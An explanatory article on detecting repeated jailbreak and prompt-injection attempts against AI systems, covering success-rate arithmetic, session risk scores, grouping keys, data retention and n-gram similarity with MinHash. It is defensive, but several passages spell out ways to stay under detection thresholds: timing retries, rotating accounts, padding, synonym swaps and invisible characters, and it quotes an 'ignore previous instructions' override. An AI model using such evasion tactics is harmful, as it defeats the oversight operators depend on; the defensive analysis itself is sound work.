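# Tracking repeated adversarial probing of an AI system: prompt similarity, sliding windows and lockout

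## Why repeated attempts matter and what a tracking system does

Companies limit what the AI systems they run will do, and some users respond to a refusal by rewording the request. Probing means trying repeatedly to find an input that gets past a system's safeguards. A defender tracks probing by keeping a history for each user, so that the system responds differently to the tenth version of a forbidden request than to the first, much as a bank's website locks an account after several wrong passwords.

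In a harmless example of repeated attempts, a programming course gives its students a tutoring chatbot that the operator has set up to offer hints and explain errors but withhold finished solutions. A student with a deadline asks for the full solution to exercise 4. The chatbot declines and offers to work through the problem step by step, which counts as a refusal. The student then asks for "the complete code", then for a model answer to check against, then claims to be a teaching assistant. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (Maiorano, 2026) treats this as a realistic threat, in which students rephrase a request until one version works. The paper used synthetic test prompts, so it doesn't measure how many real students do this.

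Two terms for such attempts, jailbreak and prompt injection, overlap. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce a response it would otherwise refuse. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses "prompt injection" only for malicious instructions hidden in material that the model reads during a task, such as an email it has to summarize. Maiorano also uses the term for instructions that the user types, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions and hand over the solution. The typed kind is called direct prompt injection and the hidden kind indirect. The difference matters for tracking because an indirect injection arrives through the victim's account, so that account's history would point to the wrong person.

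Most safeguards look at one exchange at a time, according to *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026). A per-prompt, or stateless, filter checks a single prompt or reply without looking at earlier ones, so the student's ninth rewording has the same chance of getting through as the first. Stateful detection also uses the history of earlier prompts. The idea entered machine-learning security with image classifiers (programs that label pictures), when *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed storing each user's recent queries and banning users whose queries were suspiciously alike. Work from 2026, including the paper by Mishra and colleagues, applies the idea to language models.

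### Why repetition pays

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and suppose the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds of the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 - p. All of k attempts fail with probability (1 - p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 - (1 - p)^k.

If a safeguard stops 99 attempts in 100, p is 0.01, and an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, 63% in 100, and 95% in 300. Halving p to 0.005 only doubles the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance, to about 600. A patient person could make that many, and a script makes it almost effortless.

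Even an identical prompt can draw a refusal once and an answer the next time, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, an older open model, 100 times each without changing the wording. For half of the requests, at least one of the 100 responses counted as a success under one of their evaluators, a second language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. In the team's main benchmark, the same evaluator had counted no successes when Llama 2 received the 50 requests in plain form. The team did not establish how accurate this evaluator was, so the 50% figure is uncertain. Under a cruder check, which counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, every request succeeded at least once.

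Real attempts are not independent, though, and published attack tests show how far off the formula can be. The figures below all concern prompt injection. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat reported the Claude Opus 4.6 figures from the February 2026 system card, the safety document that Anthropic publishes with a model. In that test, the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. The last two rows come from the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. The final column is the formula's prediction from the single-attempt rate.

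| Model | One attempt | Attempts | Measured success | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

In every row, repeated attempts raise the attacker's chance of success, but by less than the formula predicts. For Opus 4.5, the prediction is close at ten attempts but far too high at 100.

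Much of the gap comes from averaging. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests against several leading models of the time. For each request, the chance of success rose with the number of attempts, in line with the formula. The average over all requests rose much more slowly, because some requests had a tiny chance of success per attempt and kept the average down long after the easy ones had been jailbroken.

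Two requests are enough to reproduce the effect. If one succeeds on 10% of attempts and the other on 0.01%, the average single-attempt rate is about 5%, from which the formula predicts 99% success after 100 attempts. The true average is about 50%, because by then the first request is almost certain to have succeeded and the second has only a 1% chance of having done so. A plot of the average would therefore seem to level off at 50%. It actually keeps rising slowly towards 100% if the second request has even a tiny chance of success per attempt, and stays at 50% only if that chance is exactly zero. These two cases are hard to distinguish in a test with a few hundred attempts.

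Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. A student who learns from the first refusal that the word "solution" is a problem will avoid it in the second request, so p rises from one attempt to the next. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the formula may not describe such adaptive attacks. It is a rough guide to why many attempts are worth more than one, but a poor forecast for any particular service. According to the International AI Safety Report (2025), sophisticated attackers with ten attempts get past safeguards about half the time.

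A low success rate per attempt can therefore hide how many scenarios an attacker eventually breaks. In one coding test in the Opus 5 system card, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios it had been tuned on. Only 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls this setting deliberately permissive, partly because repeated attempts increase a real attacker's chance of detection. But repetition makes detection more likely only if someone keeps a record of the attempts.

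Per-prompt filters and safer models lower p in the formula, while tracking lowers k, the number of attempts an attacker gets before the system intervenes. If p is 0.01 and the system cuts the attacker off after five failures, the attacker has about a 5% chance of succeeding before the cutoff.

### Telling attackers from persistent users

Cutting people off after five failures is easy, but legitimate users repeat themselves too. A second student may reword a question about exercise 4 four times because the explanations made no sense, and this superficially looks much like the first student's campaign.

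Three measures describe how well a detector separates the two. The counts below come from *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026), which tests a scoring rule that flags whole conversations based on all their turns.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack conversations | 534 | 54 | 588 |
| Legitimate conversations | 121 | 9,945 | 10,066 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector flags. In this table, it flags 534 of 588, or 90.8%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are real attacks, here 534 of 655, or 81.5%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate conversations that the detector flags, here 121 of 10,066, or 1.2%.

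These numbers depend on the test data. The detector searches for suspicious phrases, and Corll assembled nearly all the attack conversations from phrases in a public collection of jailbreak prompts. On two other collections, whose attacks use innocent-sounding language throughout, recall was zero. Precision also depends on how common attacks are. The test set had one attack for every 17 legitimate conversations, and on a service where attacks are rarer, precision would be lower even if recall and the false positive rate stayed the same.

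The false positive rate per user can be much higher than the rate per conversation, because users have many conversations and the repeated-attempt formula applies to them too. At a rate of 1.2% per conversation, a legitimate student with 50 conversations in a term would have a 45% chance of at least one false flag if the flags were independent. They probably are not, since some people's habits of phrasing will trigger a detector repeatedly while other people never trigger it.

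### One prompt through the system

The first student, who has asked twice for the solution to exercise 4, now types a third version: "Show me what a finished exercise 4 should look like." The per-prompt filter still checks this request, and Mishra and colleagues design their session layer to run alongside such filters rather than replace them. If the tutor refuses this request too, a tracking system takes five steps, the last of them at a later time.

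The tracking system first assigns the prompt to a session, which is the set of prompts that a defender treats as one actor's activity. The session might be the current conversation, everything since login, or the account's recent history. If the student opened a new chat window after the second refusal, a system that groups prompts by conversation would miss the two earlier requests, but one that groups them by account would include them.

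Next the system compares the prompt with that history. If the student has changed only a word or two, the system can detect the near-duplicate by counting the words or short phrases that the two versions share. The third request shares little with "give me the full solution" except its purpose. To catch that kind of similarity, a system can use an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text or image so that similar items lie close together. A second model computes an embedding for each prompt, and the distance between two embeddings measures how alike the prompts are.

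The result feeds into the session risk score, a single number that combines the evidence from every prompt in the session. Suppose a refused request adds one point, and a refused request that closely resembles an earlier refused one adds two. The student's first attempt brings the score to 1, the second to 3 and the third to 5, although no single prompt adds more than two points. An ordinary question about loops adds nothing, however often the student asks it.

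The score then determines the response. If the operator sets a warning at 5 points and a block at 9, the student now sees a message saying that the tutor will not provide finished solutions and that further attempts will pause the chat. If the student tries twice more, the score reaches 9 and a cooldown begins, a short block that ends by itself. A lockout is more severe and lasts until a long timer ends or someone reviews the case. A tutoring service would have little reason to use one for a single evening of repeated requests. According to Mishra and colleagues, a system can also respond to a crossed threshold by adding friction, writing the session to an audit log, or routing the user to a stricter policy.

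Finally, the system lowers the score as time passes, say by one point an hour. Otherwise, every account used for long enough would collect enough refusals to be blocked. A student who stops at the warning is back at zero five hours later and can ask about exercise 4 the next morning.

Because points expire over time, an attacker can also learn how often they can retry without triggering the warning. If each retry adds two points and one point comes off every hour, someone who retries every two hours never reaches the warning. They can make 12 attempts a day, so with p at 0.01 they need a little over eight days to make 100 attempts and have a 63% chance of at least one success. A script facing only a per-prompt filter could make that many attempts in minutes. An attacker who doesn't want to wait eight days could open a second account.

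## Deciding which prompts belong to the same user

A second account defeats the tutor's tracking because the system files prompts by account, and the new account has no history. Every tracking system needs a label, called a grouping key, to decide which earlier prompts to compare with the current one. Ideally, the key would be hard for an attacker to change and unique to one person, but every key available in practice fails to meet at least one of these requirements.

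Some keys for grouping prompts apply only when a company builds its own product on someone else's model. The company's software sends prompts directly to the model through an application programming interface (API). An API key is a secret code that identifies the account that the model's provider charges. An end-user identifier is a label the software attaches to each prompt to show which of the company's customers wrote it.

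| Grouping key | What it ties together | How an attacker resets it | Innocent people it can lump together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Rewordings in one chat | Opens a new chat | Almost nobody |
| Login | Several chats in one sitting | Logs out and in again | People sharing a logged-in computer |
| End-user identifier | One person's prompts inside another company's product | Registers again with that product | All customers, if the product sends one label for everybody |
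| Account | Weeks of prompts from any device | Opens another account | A family sharing a login, or a product's entire customer base |
| API key | Prompts from one program | Creates a new key on the same account | Everyone who uses the program |
| Network address | Accounts used from one place | Switches network, or relays traffic through another address | A school or an office |
| Device | Accounts used on one computer or phone | Clears the browser's data or changes device | Users of a library computer |
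| Payment method | Accounts that share a card | Pays with another card | A family or company with one card |

Keys that link accounts tend to group more strangers together. A school often has a single public network address, so thirty students asking about exercise 4 in a computer room can look like one person making thirty similar requests. A shared address or card is therefore a better reason to look more closely than to block.

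Stolen API keys cause a different error. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A history filed under that key would have mixed the criminals' prompts with the rightful owner's.

Business accounts are a harder case because one account may serve thousands of people. If the company behind the tutor buys access to a model from OpenAI, OpenAI sees every student's refused requests as coming from a single customer. In the forum thread *API Policy Violation Warning*, a developer whose app had thousands of public users described receiving a warning about the whole account and planned to ban the repeat offenders.

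OpenAI's remedy is an end-user identifier called a safety identifier. OpenAI tells developers to send a hash (a short computed code) of each user's name or email address, and a session ID for visitors who have not logged in. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends the identifier but does not require it. If a company leaves it out, suspicious activity can make the entire organisation lose access, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. Identifiers let OpenAI suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, gives its customers a similar warning about requests without an identifier.

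The identifier's reliability depends on the product that supplies it. It does not carry over between OpenAI's APIs or sessions, so the developer has to send the same value each time. OpenAI leaves it to the developer to stop a blocked user from registering again, and says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. A dishonest developer could presumably invent a new identifier for every prompt, which would leave the organisation's account as the only useful way to link the prompts.

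### What the history contains

After scoring a new prompt, the system stores a record of it under the key, with the time and whether the model refused, and deletes any records that have passed the storage limit.

The record can hold the full text, hashes or an embedding. Full text is the most useful form and the most intrusive. A reviewer can read it when a student appeals against a lockout, but so can anyone who breaks into the database. Students may tell a tutor about private matters such as an illness or a failed exam.

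A hash reveals less than the prompt itself, but an ordinary hash changes completely when a single letter of the prompt changes, so it can only detect exact copies. To catch near-duplicates, a system can cut each input into small pieces, hash the pieces and count how many match. Blacklight, which detects attacks on image classifiers, works this way (Lee, Fang and Chang, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, 2026).

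Embeddings can also match inputs whose details differ throughout. Chen and colleagues stored a list of 256 numbers for each image instead of the image itself, partly because keeping users' queries longer than necessary creates a privacy risk. But a useful prompt embedding must preserve some of the prompt's meaning, so it still contains information about the user. A reviewer also can't read an embedding when someone appeals.

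Storage costs very little. Chen and colleagues considered a user who sends 1,800 images a minute for 100 hours. The 10.8 million records would take 5.5 gigabytes and cost the provider about $0.14 a month at the prices of the time. Privacy concerns are likely to limit the length of a stored history before cost does.

A system can limit the history by number of prompts or by time. If an AI tutor keeps only the last 20 prompts, a student can push every refusal out of the record by asking 20 harmless questions about loops. If it keeps every prompt from the past day, extra questions won't remove the refusals, but the student can wait a day for them to expire.

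Chen and colleagues calculated how each limit would affect an attacker who knew when the next query would trigger a detection and always stopped just before it. Their most effective attack normally triggered 97 detections. With a 100-hour history, the attacker would have to wait 100 hours 97 times, a total of 9,700 hours, or more than a year. With a history of the last 10,000 queries, the attacker would need about 970,000 queries to keep clearing earlier ones from the record. Those queries would have cost roughly $1,500 on a commercial image service, compared with $20 for the attack without a defence. A longer history increases the wait or the number of queries needed, but it also requires storing more of every user's data.

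The same paper suggests clearing a user's history after a detection, which works in its design because a ban follows. A tutor that only issues a warning should keep the records, or the student would have an empty history after every warning.

### Retention and exemptions

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days, or longer if that is legally required or needed to prevent harm. The logs may contain prompts, replies and the results of automated classifiers. A detector that relies on them can usually look back no further than a month.

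Many businesses handle data, such as health records, that they cannot leave with a supplier for a month, and they can apply for an exemption. Under Zero Data Retention, OpenAI does not keep an approved customer's prompts or replies after processing them. The main exception is images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review.

When a customer is exempt from data retention, the provider loses much of what tracking depends on. OpenAI says in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing safety systems for these customers evaluate each interaction individually, and it lists repeated probing and coordination across accounts among the risks that require looking at more than one interaction. OpenAI still limits a zero-retention customer's access when suspicious cyber activity passes certain thresholds, which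 suggests that a provider can count how often its classifier fires without keeping the text that triggered it.

Counting refusals is a weaker way to detect repeated probing than comparing the text of prompts. Under the tutor's scoring rule, the system blocks the student on the fifth refusal if it has the text of earlier prompts. Without that text, it cannot add the extra point for a repeated request, so the block comes on the ninth. A reworded request that the per-prompt filter misses then adds nothing to the score and leaves no text for later comparison. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, also warns that detection may be less accurate for customers it has exempted from human review.

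Some attackers use the exemptions deliberately. Anthropic describes a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform used a zero-retention service to hide the content of their prompts. The investigation began when a per-prompt classifier blocked a request about making a virus more transmissible. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero retention.

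In 2026, Anthropic tried to close this gap by ending the exemption for its most capable models. It introduced 30-day retention with Claude Fable 5. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that Anthropic did this because effective detection requires data it can correlate across time and accounts. At first, Anthropic did not offer zero retention for these models on any platform. Many business customers objected, especially those in regulated industries.

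Anthropic offers eligible customers zero data retention on the Fable models for a limited time and only for internal business applications. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes this as a reversal, but the terms are narrower than the headline suggests. The offer is an interim arrangement until customers can keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control, an option Anthropic is introducing in phases from autumn 2026.

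OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August. The customer either stores the content or holds its encryption keys, and automated software looks for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem. Its staff cannot read the prompts, but software still does, so the system protects customers more from employees than from automated analysis. If it works as described, it would restore the comparison between attempts that zero retention currently prevents.

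### Accounts used per success

Even a complete history of a user's prompts is of little use if an attacker can open a new account for free. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that attackers can open any number of accounts but must pay something for each, such as the cost of a phone number or a credit card. Each detection closes one account, so the defence can be measured by how many accounts an attacker loses per successful attack.

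Two standard attacks on the image classifier that Chen and colleagues protected always succeeded eventually, but they used an average of 6,377 and 288 accounts. Both made about 51 queries per account, and the detector could hardly have acted sooner because it needs 50 earlier queries for its comparison. The most effective attack that Chen and colleagues designed against their own defence used a neural network to disguise each image. This raised the number of queries per account to about 138 and reduced the number of accounts used to 97. However, the attack succeeded in only 76% of runs, and the 97 excludes accounts lost in failed runs.

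Attacks on chatbots can need far fewer attempts, so the numbers are smaller. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p and the system closes an account after m failures, the average number of accounts per success is

1 / (1 - (1 - p)^m).

With p at 0.01 and a lockout after five failures, an attacker needs about 20 accounts per success. If a new account takes only a free email address, creating 20 is a nuisance. If each one costs $5 to set up, a success costs about $100. Better per-prompt filters that halve p would double both the cost and the number of accounts, to about 40. If the tutor accepts only university logins, it is better protected than most services, because a student has one login and cannot buy another.

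Public services have no such advantage against well-funded opponents. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced each banned account with a new one. The developers mostly wanted good answers in bulk and had less need to get past refusals, so their campaigns are better evidence of how easily accounts can be obtained than of how jailbreakers behave.

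Linking accounts can let a provider close hundreds of them after a single detection. Anthropic connected the accounts in these campaigns through network addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. By September 2026, it was attributing suspicious accounts to an organisation and acting against them together, instead of banning them one at a time. It also requires some users to verify their identity and bans those who fail. Even so, when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

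Prompts from one account can also come from several users. One account that Anthropic investigated was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer used it to draft a grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. A session risk score for that account would have combined this customer's prompts with those of people who had nothing to do with the research.

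### Comparing prompts across all users

A defender can also compare each prompt with prompts from all users, regardless of who sent them. Lee and colleagues point out that an attacker with several accounts can bypass the account-based method of Chen and colleagues. Blacklight checks each query against a single database of hashes from all earlier queries, so an attacker's earlier queries still count after they switch accounts. TwinGate, a detector for language models, also works without user identities.

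Checking prompts against a database shared across accounts catches some attacks that individual account histories miss. If 300 people copy the same jailbreak from a forum and each tries it once, no account contains a repeated attempt, but the shared database has a match from the second person onwards.

However, strangers often have innocent reasons to send similar things. Lee and colleagues give the example of security camera stills, which a similarity detector may flag because each frame resembles the last. The tutor has the same problem the night before a deadline, when 200 students ask about exercise 4 in much the same words. Using account histories would mean comparing each student's questions only with their own earlier ones.

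The number of accidental matches also grows with the size of the database. Suppose two unrelated prompts have a 1 in 100,000 chance of looking alike. A prompt compared with 100 earlier ones from the same account then has about a 0.1% chance of at least one accidental match. If it were compared with a million prompts from all users, it would have ten accidental matches on average and almost always at least one. A shared database therefore has to define similarity much more strictly or require many matches, and either change makes it easier for a careful attacker to stay below the threshold.

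Lee and colleagues reduce these false alarms with a second test, which checks whether successive queries appear to depend on the classifier's earlier answers. This helps distinguish an attacker, who chooses each image based on the previous result, from a camera, which records its next frame regardless of the classifier's output. The test would help the tutor less, since a confused student also rewords a question in response to the previous answer.

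A match between prompts from different users also gives little reason to lock anyone out. If a student's first prompt of the term resembles a known jailbreak, the tutor can reasonably refuse it, but the student has not yet made repeated attempts. An operator could decide whether to refuse a prompt by comparing it with the shared database under a strict similarity threshold, and decide whether to lock the user out by comparing it with the account's history under a looser one.

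## Measuring near-duplicate prompts by set overlap

Applying a similarity threshold requires a number for how alike two prompts are. For near-duplicates, that number can be calculated from the words or short phrases the prompts share. Search engine developers needed such a number in the 1990s, when slightly altered copies of the same pages were spreading across the web. Broder's *On the resemblance and containment of documents* set out the method in 1997 and described a test on more than 30 million web pages.

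### From two prompts to one number

The procedure has four steps:

1. Convert both prompts to lower case and strip the punctuation, so that "Exercise four!" and "exercise four" match.
2. Remove any fixed text that software adds to every prompt.
3. Cut what remains into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or characters, and keep each distinct n-gram once.
4. Divide the number of n-grams that the prompts share by the number of distinct n-grams in both together.

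If A and B are the two sets of n-grams, the result is the Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

J is the number of n-grams in both sets divided by the number in at least one. This measure, which Broder called resemblance, is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share no n-grams.

The first step may need to handle more than capitals and punctuation. An attacker can put invisible characters inside words so that two prompts look identical on screen but share almost no n-grams. Corll's software removes these characters and converts unusual forms of letters to ordinary ones before searching for patterns.

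Skipping the second step makes unrelated prompts look alike. Suppose the tutor's software puts the same 40 words of instructions in front of every student's message. Two ten-word questions with no words in common would still share the 38 word trigrams entirely within the instructions. Each prompt would have only ten other trigrams, so J would be 38/58, or 0.66, when it should be 0.

A model provider may not know which text its business customers add to prompts. Broder, Glassman and colleagues, in *Syntactic Clustering of the Web*, had a similar problem with web pages and solved it by ignoring any n-gram that appeared in more than 1,000 documents. Nearly all of the most common n-grams were machine-generated. A provider could do the same with prompts, but it would then also ignore a jailbreak that thousands of people had copied from a forum. It would be safer to compile the list of n-grams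 to ignore from traffic the provider has already checked.

### Words, trigrams and characters

The request "Please give me the full solution to exercise four now" has ten words and therefore eight word trigrams, from "please give me" to "exercise four now". If the student changes "now" to "today", only the last trigram changes. The two versions share seven trigrams out of nine distinct ones, so J is 7/9, or 0.78.

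Changing "full" to "complete" alters three trigrams, because a word in the middle of a sentence belongs to three of them. The versions then share five trigrams out of 11, and J falls to 0.45. With single words instead of trigrams, J is 0.82 for both edits, because nine words out of 11 match.

The table compares the original request with four others. The character trigrams are runs of three characters, including spaces.

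| Second prompt | Single words | Word trigrams | Character trigrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| "now" becomes "today" | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| "full" becomes "complete" | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| "solution" becomes "s0lution", with a zero | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| "Please give me the first hint for exercise four now" | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.51 |

The last prompt is a legitimate request for a hint. With a threshold of 0.5, single words and character trigrams would count it as a near-duplicate of the request for the solution. Word trigrams would not, but they would also miss the prompt that changes "full" to "complete". A threshold of about 0.35 for word trigrams, or 0.65 for single words or character trigrams, would classify all four prompts correctly. A threshold chosen for one kind of n-gram is therefore of little use for another.

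Edits affect the overlap score least when prompts are compared by single words, but this comparison doesn't account for word order. Broder points out that two texts can match perfectly when one is a rearrangement of the other. Common words such as "the" and "me" also raise the score, though they are weak evidence of what someone wants.

Word trigrams preserve some of the word order, and unrelated prompts rarely share many of them. But they are also more sensitive to edits. Broder warns that long n-grams may be too sensitive to small alterations, since changing one word affects as many as n of them.

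Character n-grams handle misspellings best, whether accidental or deliberate. Replacing an "o" in "solution" with a zero makes it a different word but changes only three of the request's character trigrams. Character n-grams also work in languages written without spaces between words, such as Chinese and Japanese. Very short ones have a similar weakness to single words, because unrelated English sentences share many sequences such as "the" and "ing".

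Because a set contains each n-gram only once, repeating a sentence ten times in a prompt barely changes the score. Broder also describes a version that numbers the repetitions so that each counts separately. Ignoring repetition is probably better for detecting probing, since repeating a sentence is an easy way to make a prompt look different.

Padding is harder to deal with. If the student adds ten unrelated words to the end of the original request, all eight of its trigrams survive, but the new prompt has 18 and J is only 0.44. Broder's second measure, containment, is designed for such cases:

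C(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A|

Containment is the share of A's n-grams that also appear in B. With the earlier request as A and the padded one as B, containment is 8/8, or 1, no matter how much the student adds. But it gives false matches when A is very short. For example, "exercise four please" has only one trigram, so any later prompt that includes that phrase would contain it completely.

### How length changes the score

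One changed word matters less in a long prompt than in a short one. Suppose a prompt has m distinct n-grams and someone replaces a word in the middle with a new one. This removes n of the n-grams and adds n others, so

J = (m - n) / (m + n).

The next table gives the result for prompts of different lengths, assuming that no n-gram occurs twice.

| Words in the prompt | Single words | Word trigrams | Five-word n-grams |
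|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

A trigram score of 0.71 can mean that someone changed one word in a 20-word prompt or several words in a 100-word prompt. An operator who wants to catch one-word edits at every length would need a lower threshold for shorter prompts.

J is unreliable for very short messages, where it can miss repeated requests and flag harmless ones. "Give me the answer" and "show me the answer" ask for the same thing but share only one of their three distinct trigrams. Two-word messages have no trigrams, so comparing two of them would require dividing zero by zero. A student who types "yes, please go on" four times while working through a long explanation has done nothing wrong, but each repeat scores 1.

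### Corll's rule for repeated messages

Corll's rule for conversations compares each user message with the one before it, using the Jaccard similarity of their word trigrams. The rule applies if the similarity exceeds 0.5 for at least three consecutive pairs, which takes at least four messages. To avoid false alarms on short replies, it skips messages of fewer than 20 tokens (a token is roughly a word).

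A match adds 0.7 to Corll's session score, and the software blocks a request when the score reaches 0.7. Corll describes the bonus as close to the threshold, but with these settings the two are equal, so a match alone can get a user blocked even if no message contains a suspicious phrase.

Corll gives no separate results for the rule. The software detected all nine hand-written attack conversations, which included repeated requests among several other tactics. The other 579 combine different jailbreak phrases, so they provide little evidence about near-duplicates. It is unknown how often the rule catches real attackers or interrupts legitimate users.

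Its settings imply some gaps. The request for exercise four has only ten words, so the student could send slight variations of it indefinitely. In a 20-word prompt, replacing two words that are well apart leaves 12 of the 24 distinct trigrams shared, so J is exactly 0.5, which does not exceed the threshold. Longer prompts need more edits, but replacing about one word in nine is enough at any length. An automated attacker could easily do this with a list of synonyms.

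The rule could also block students who paste the same material into every message. Suppose a student sends four different 15-word questions, each with the same 200-word exercise. Consecutive messages share 198 of 228 trigrams, so J is 0.87, and the fourth question triggers the block. The tutor could remove pasted text before comparing messages, but then an attacker could hide a request in it. It might be better to compare only prompts the model refused, as in the tutor's scoring rule, since the model would have no reason to refuse ordinary questions about an exercise.

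Comparing only consecutive messages also misses repeated attempts that have other messages between them. If, between attempts, the student asks a long, harmless question about loops, no two consecutive messages are similar, even though the attempts may be nearly identical. Alternating between two different jailbreaks has the same effect.

To detect repeated probing, a system can compare each new prompt with every earlier one in the session and count the matches. Comparing new prompts only with the first refused request takes less computation, but it fails when someone edits a prompt gradually. If an attacker replaces one more word of a 50-word prompt each time, consecutive versions have a trigram similarity of 0.88, but after ten such edits to well-separated words, the prompt's similarity to the original is only 0.23. Broder made the same observation about drafts of a paper, where consecutive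 versions may be roughly the same but version 100 is probably far from version 1.

A system can handle both interruptions and gradual changes by linking every pair of similar prompts and examining the resulting groups. Broder and colleagues grouped web pages this way. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) applies the idea to attempts to extract a system prompt, the hidden instructions that an operator gives a model. Its detector, AdvGuard, gives each group of linked queries a score that rises with the number of queries and their similarity. Legitimate queries mostly remain alone or form small, loosely connected groups, while repeated rewordings form larger and denser ones.

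AdvGuard compares prompts by meaning rather than shared n-grams, but the same grouping would work with Jaccard scores. It applies Grubbs' test, which looks for values unusually far from the rest, instead of a fixed threshold for the group score, because typical scores vary with the number of queries and between services. The test presumably works best when most groups are harmless, since many simultaneous attacks would make a high score look normal.

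Grouping can also create false matches. If prompt A resembles B, and B resembles C, all three end up in one group even if A and C have nothing in common. A few prompts that mix two topics could therefore put a student's ordinary questions in the same group as their refused requests.

### Searching a large history with MinHash

If the tutor stores a student's last 1,000 prompts, a computer can make an exact comparison between a new prompt and each of them almost instantly, because the sets are small. Exact comparison can take far longer in a database shared across all users. Leskovec (2024), in slides for a Stanford course on large datasets, calculates that comparing every pair among a million documents would take about five days at a million comparisons a second. With ten million documents, it would take more than a year.

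MinHash reduces this work by replacing each set of n-grams with a short list of numbers. The system applies a hash function to every n-gram in a prompt, which gives each one a number that is effectively random but always the same for that n-gram. It keeps only the smallest number. It then repeats this with other hash functions, usually 100 or more, and the list of minimums is the prompt's signature.

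Signatures are useful because two prompts agree at any given position with probability J. Each distinct n-gram in the two prompts combined is equally likely to receive the smallest number. If that n-gram is in both prompts, it is the minimum for both, and the signatures agree at that position. If it is in only one, the other prompt has a larger minimum, and the signatures disagree. The chance of agreement is therefore the number of shared n-grams divided by the total number of distinct n-grams, which is the definition of J. For the change from "full" to "complete", the prompts share five of the 11 distinct trigrams, so the chance is 5/11.

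Schönhuth (2023), in *Finding Similar Items II*, gives the next step, which is to estimate J as the fraction of positions where the signatures agree. With k positions, the standard error of the estimate is

sqrt(J(1 - J) / k).

For J = 0.5 and k = 128, the standard error is 0.044. About 95% of estimates will fall between 0.41 and 0.59, so a signature alone cannot reliably distinguish a similarity of 0.48 from one of 0.52. A system that locks people out should calculate the exact similarity before acting on a borderline case, if it has kept the n-grams or their hashes.

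Broder's original version of MinHash used a single random ordering of the n-grams and kept the smallest values, instead of one value from each of many orderings. Broder considered 100 values reasonable and 200 more than enough, which took 300 to 800 bytes per document. This saves a lot of space for a web page with 1,000 n-grams, but none for a ten-word prompt with eight n-grams. For short prompts, MinHash is useful mainly for faster search.

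Even with signatures, comparing a new prompt with millions of earlier ones takes time. But Broder notes in *Identifying and Filtering Near-Duplicate Documents* that filtering near-duplicates requires knowing only whether the similarity passes a threshold. A technique called banding uses this to avoid most of the comparisons. It divides each signature into b bands of r numbers, called rows, and indexes the prompt under the contents of each band. When a new prompt arrives, the system retrieves only the earlier prompts that match it exactly in at least one band.

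If two prompts have similarity s, all r numbers in a given band agree with probability s^r. The chance that at least one of the b bands agrees is

1 - (1 - s^r)^b.

This is the repeated-attempts formula again, with bands in place of attempts. A signature of 128 numbers can form 32 bands of four rows or 16 bands of eight, with quite different results:

| Similarity of the pair | Retrieved with 32 bands of 4 | Retrieved with 16 bands of 8 |
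|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 6% |
| 0.8 | nearly 100% | 95% |

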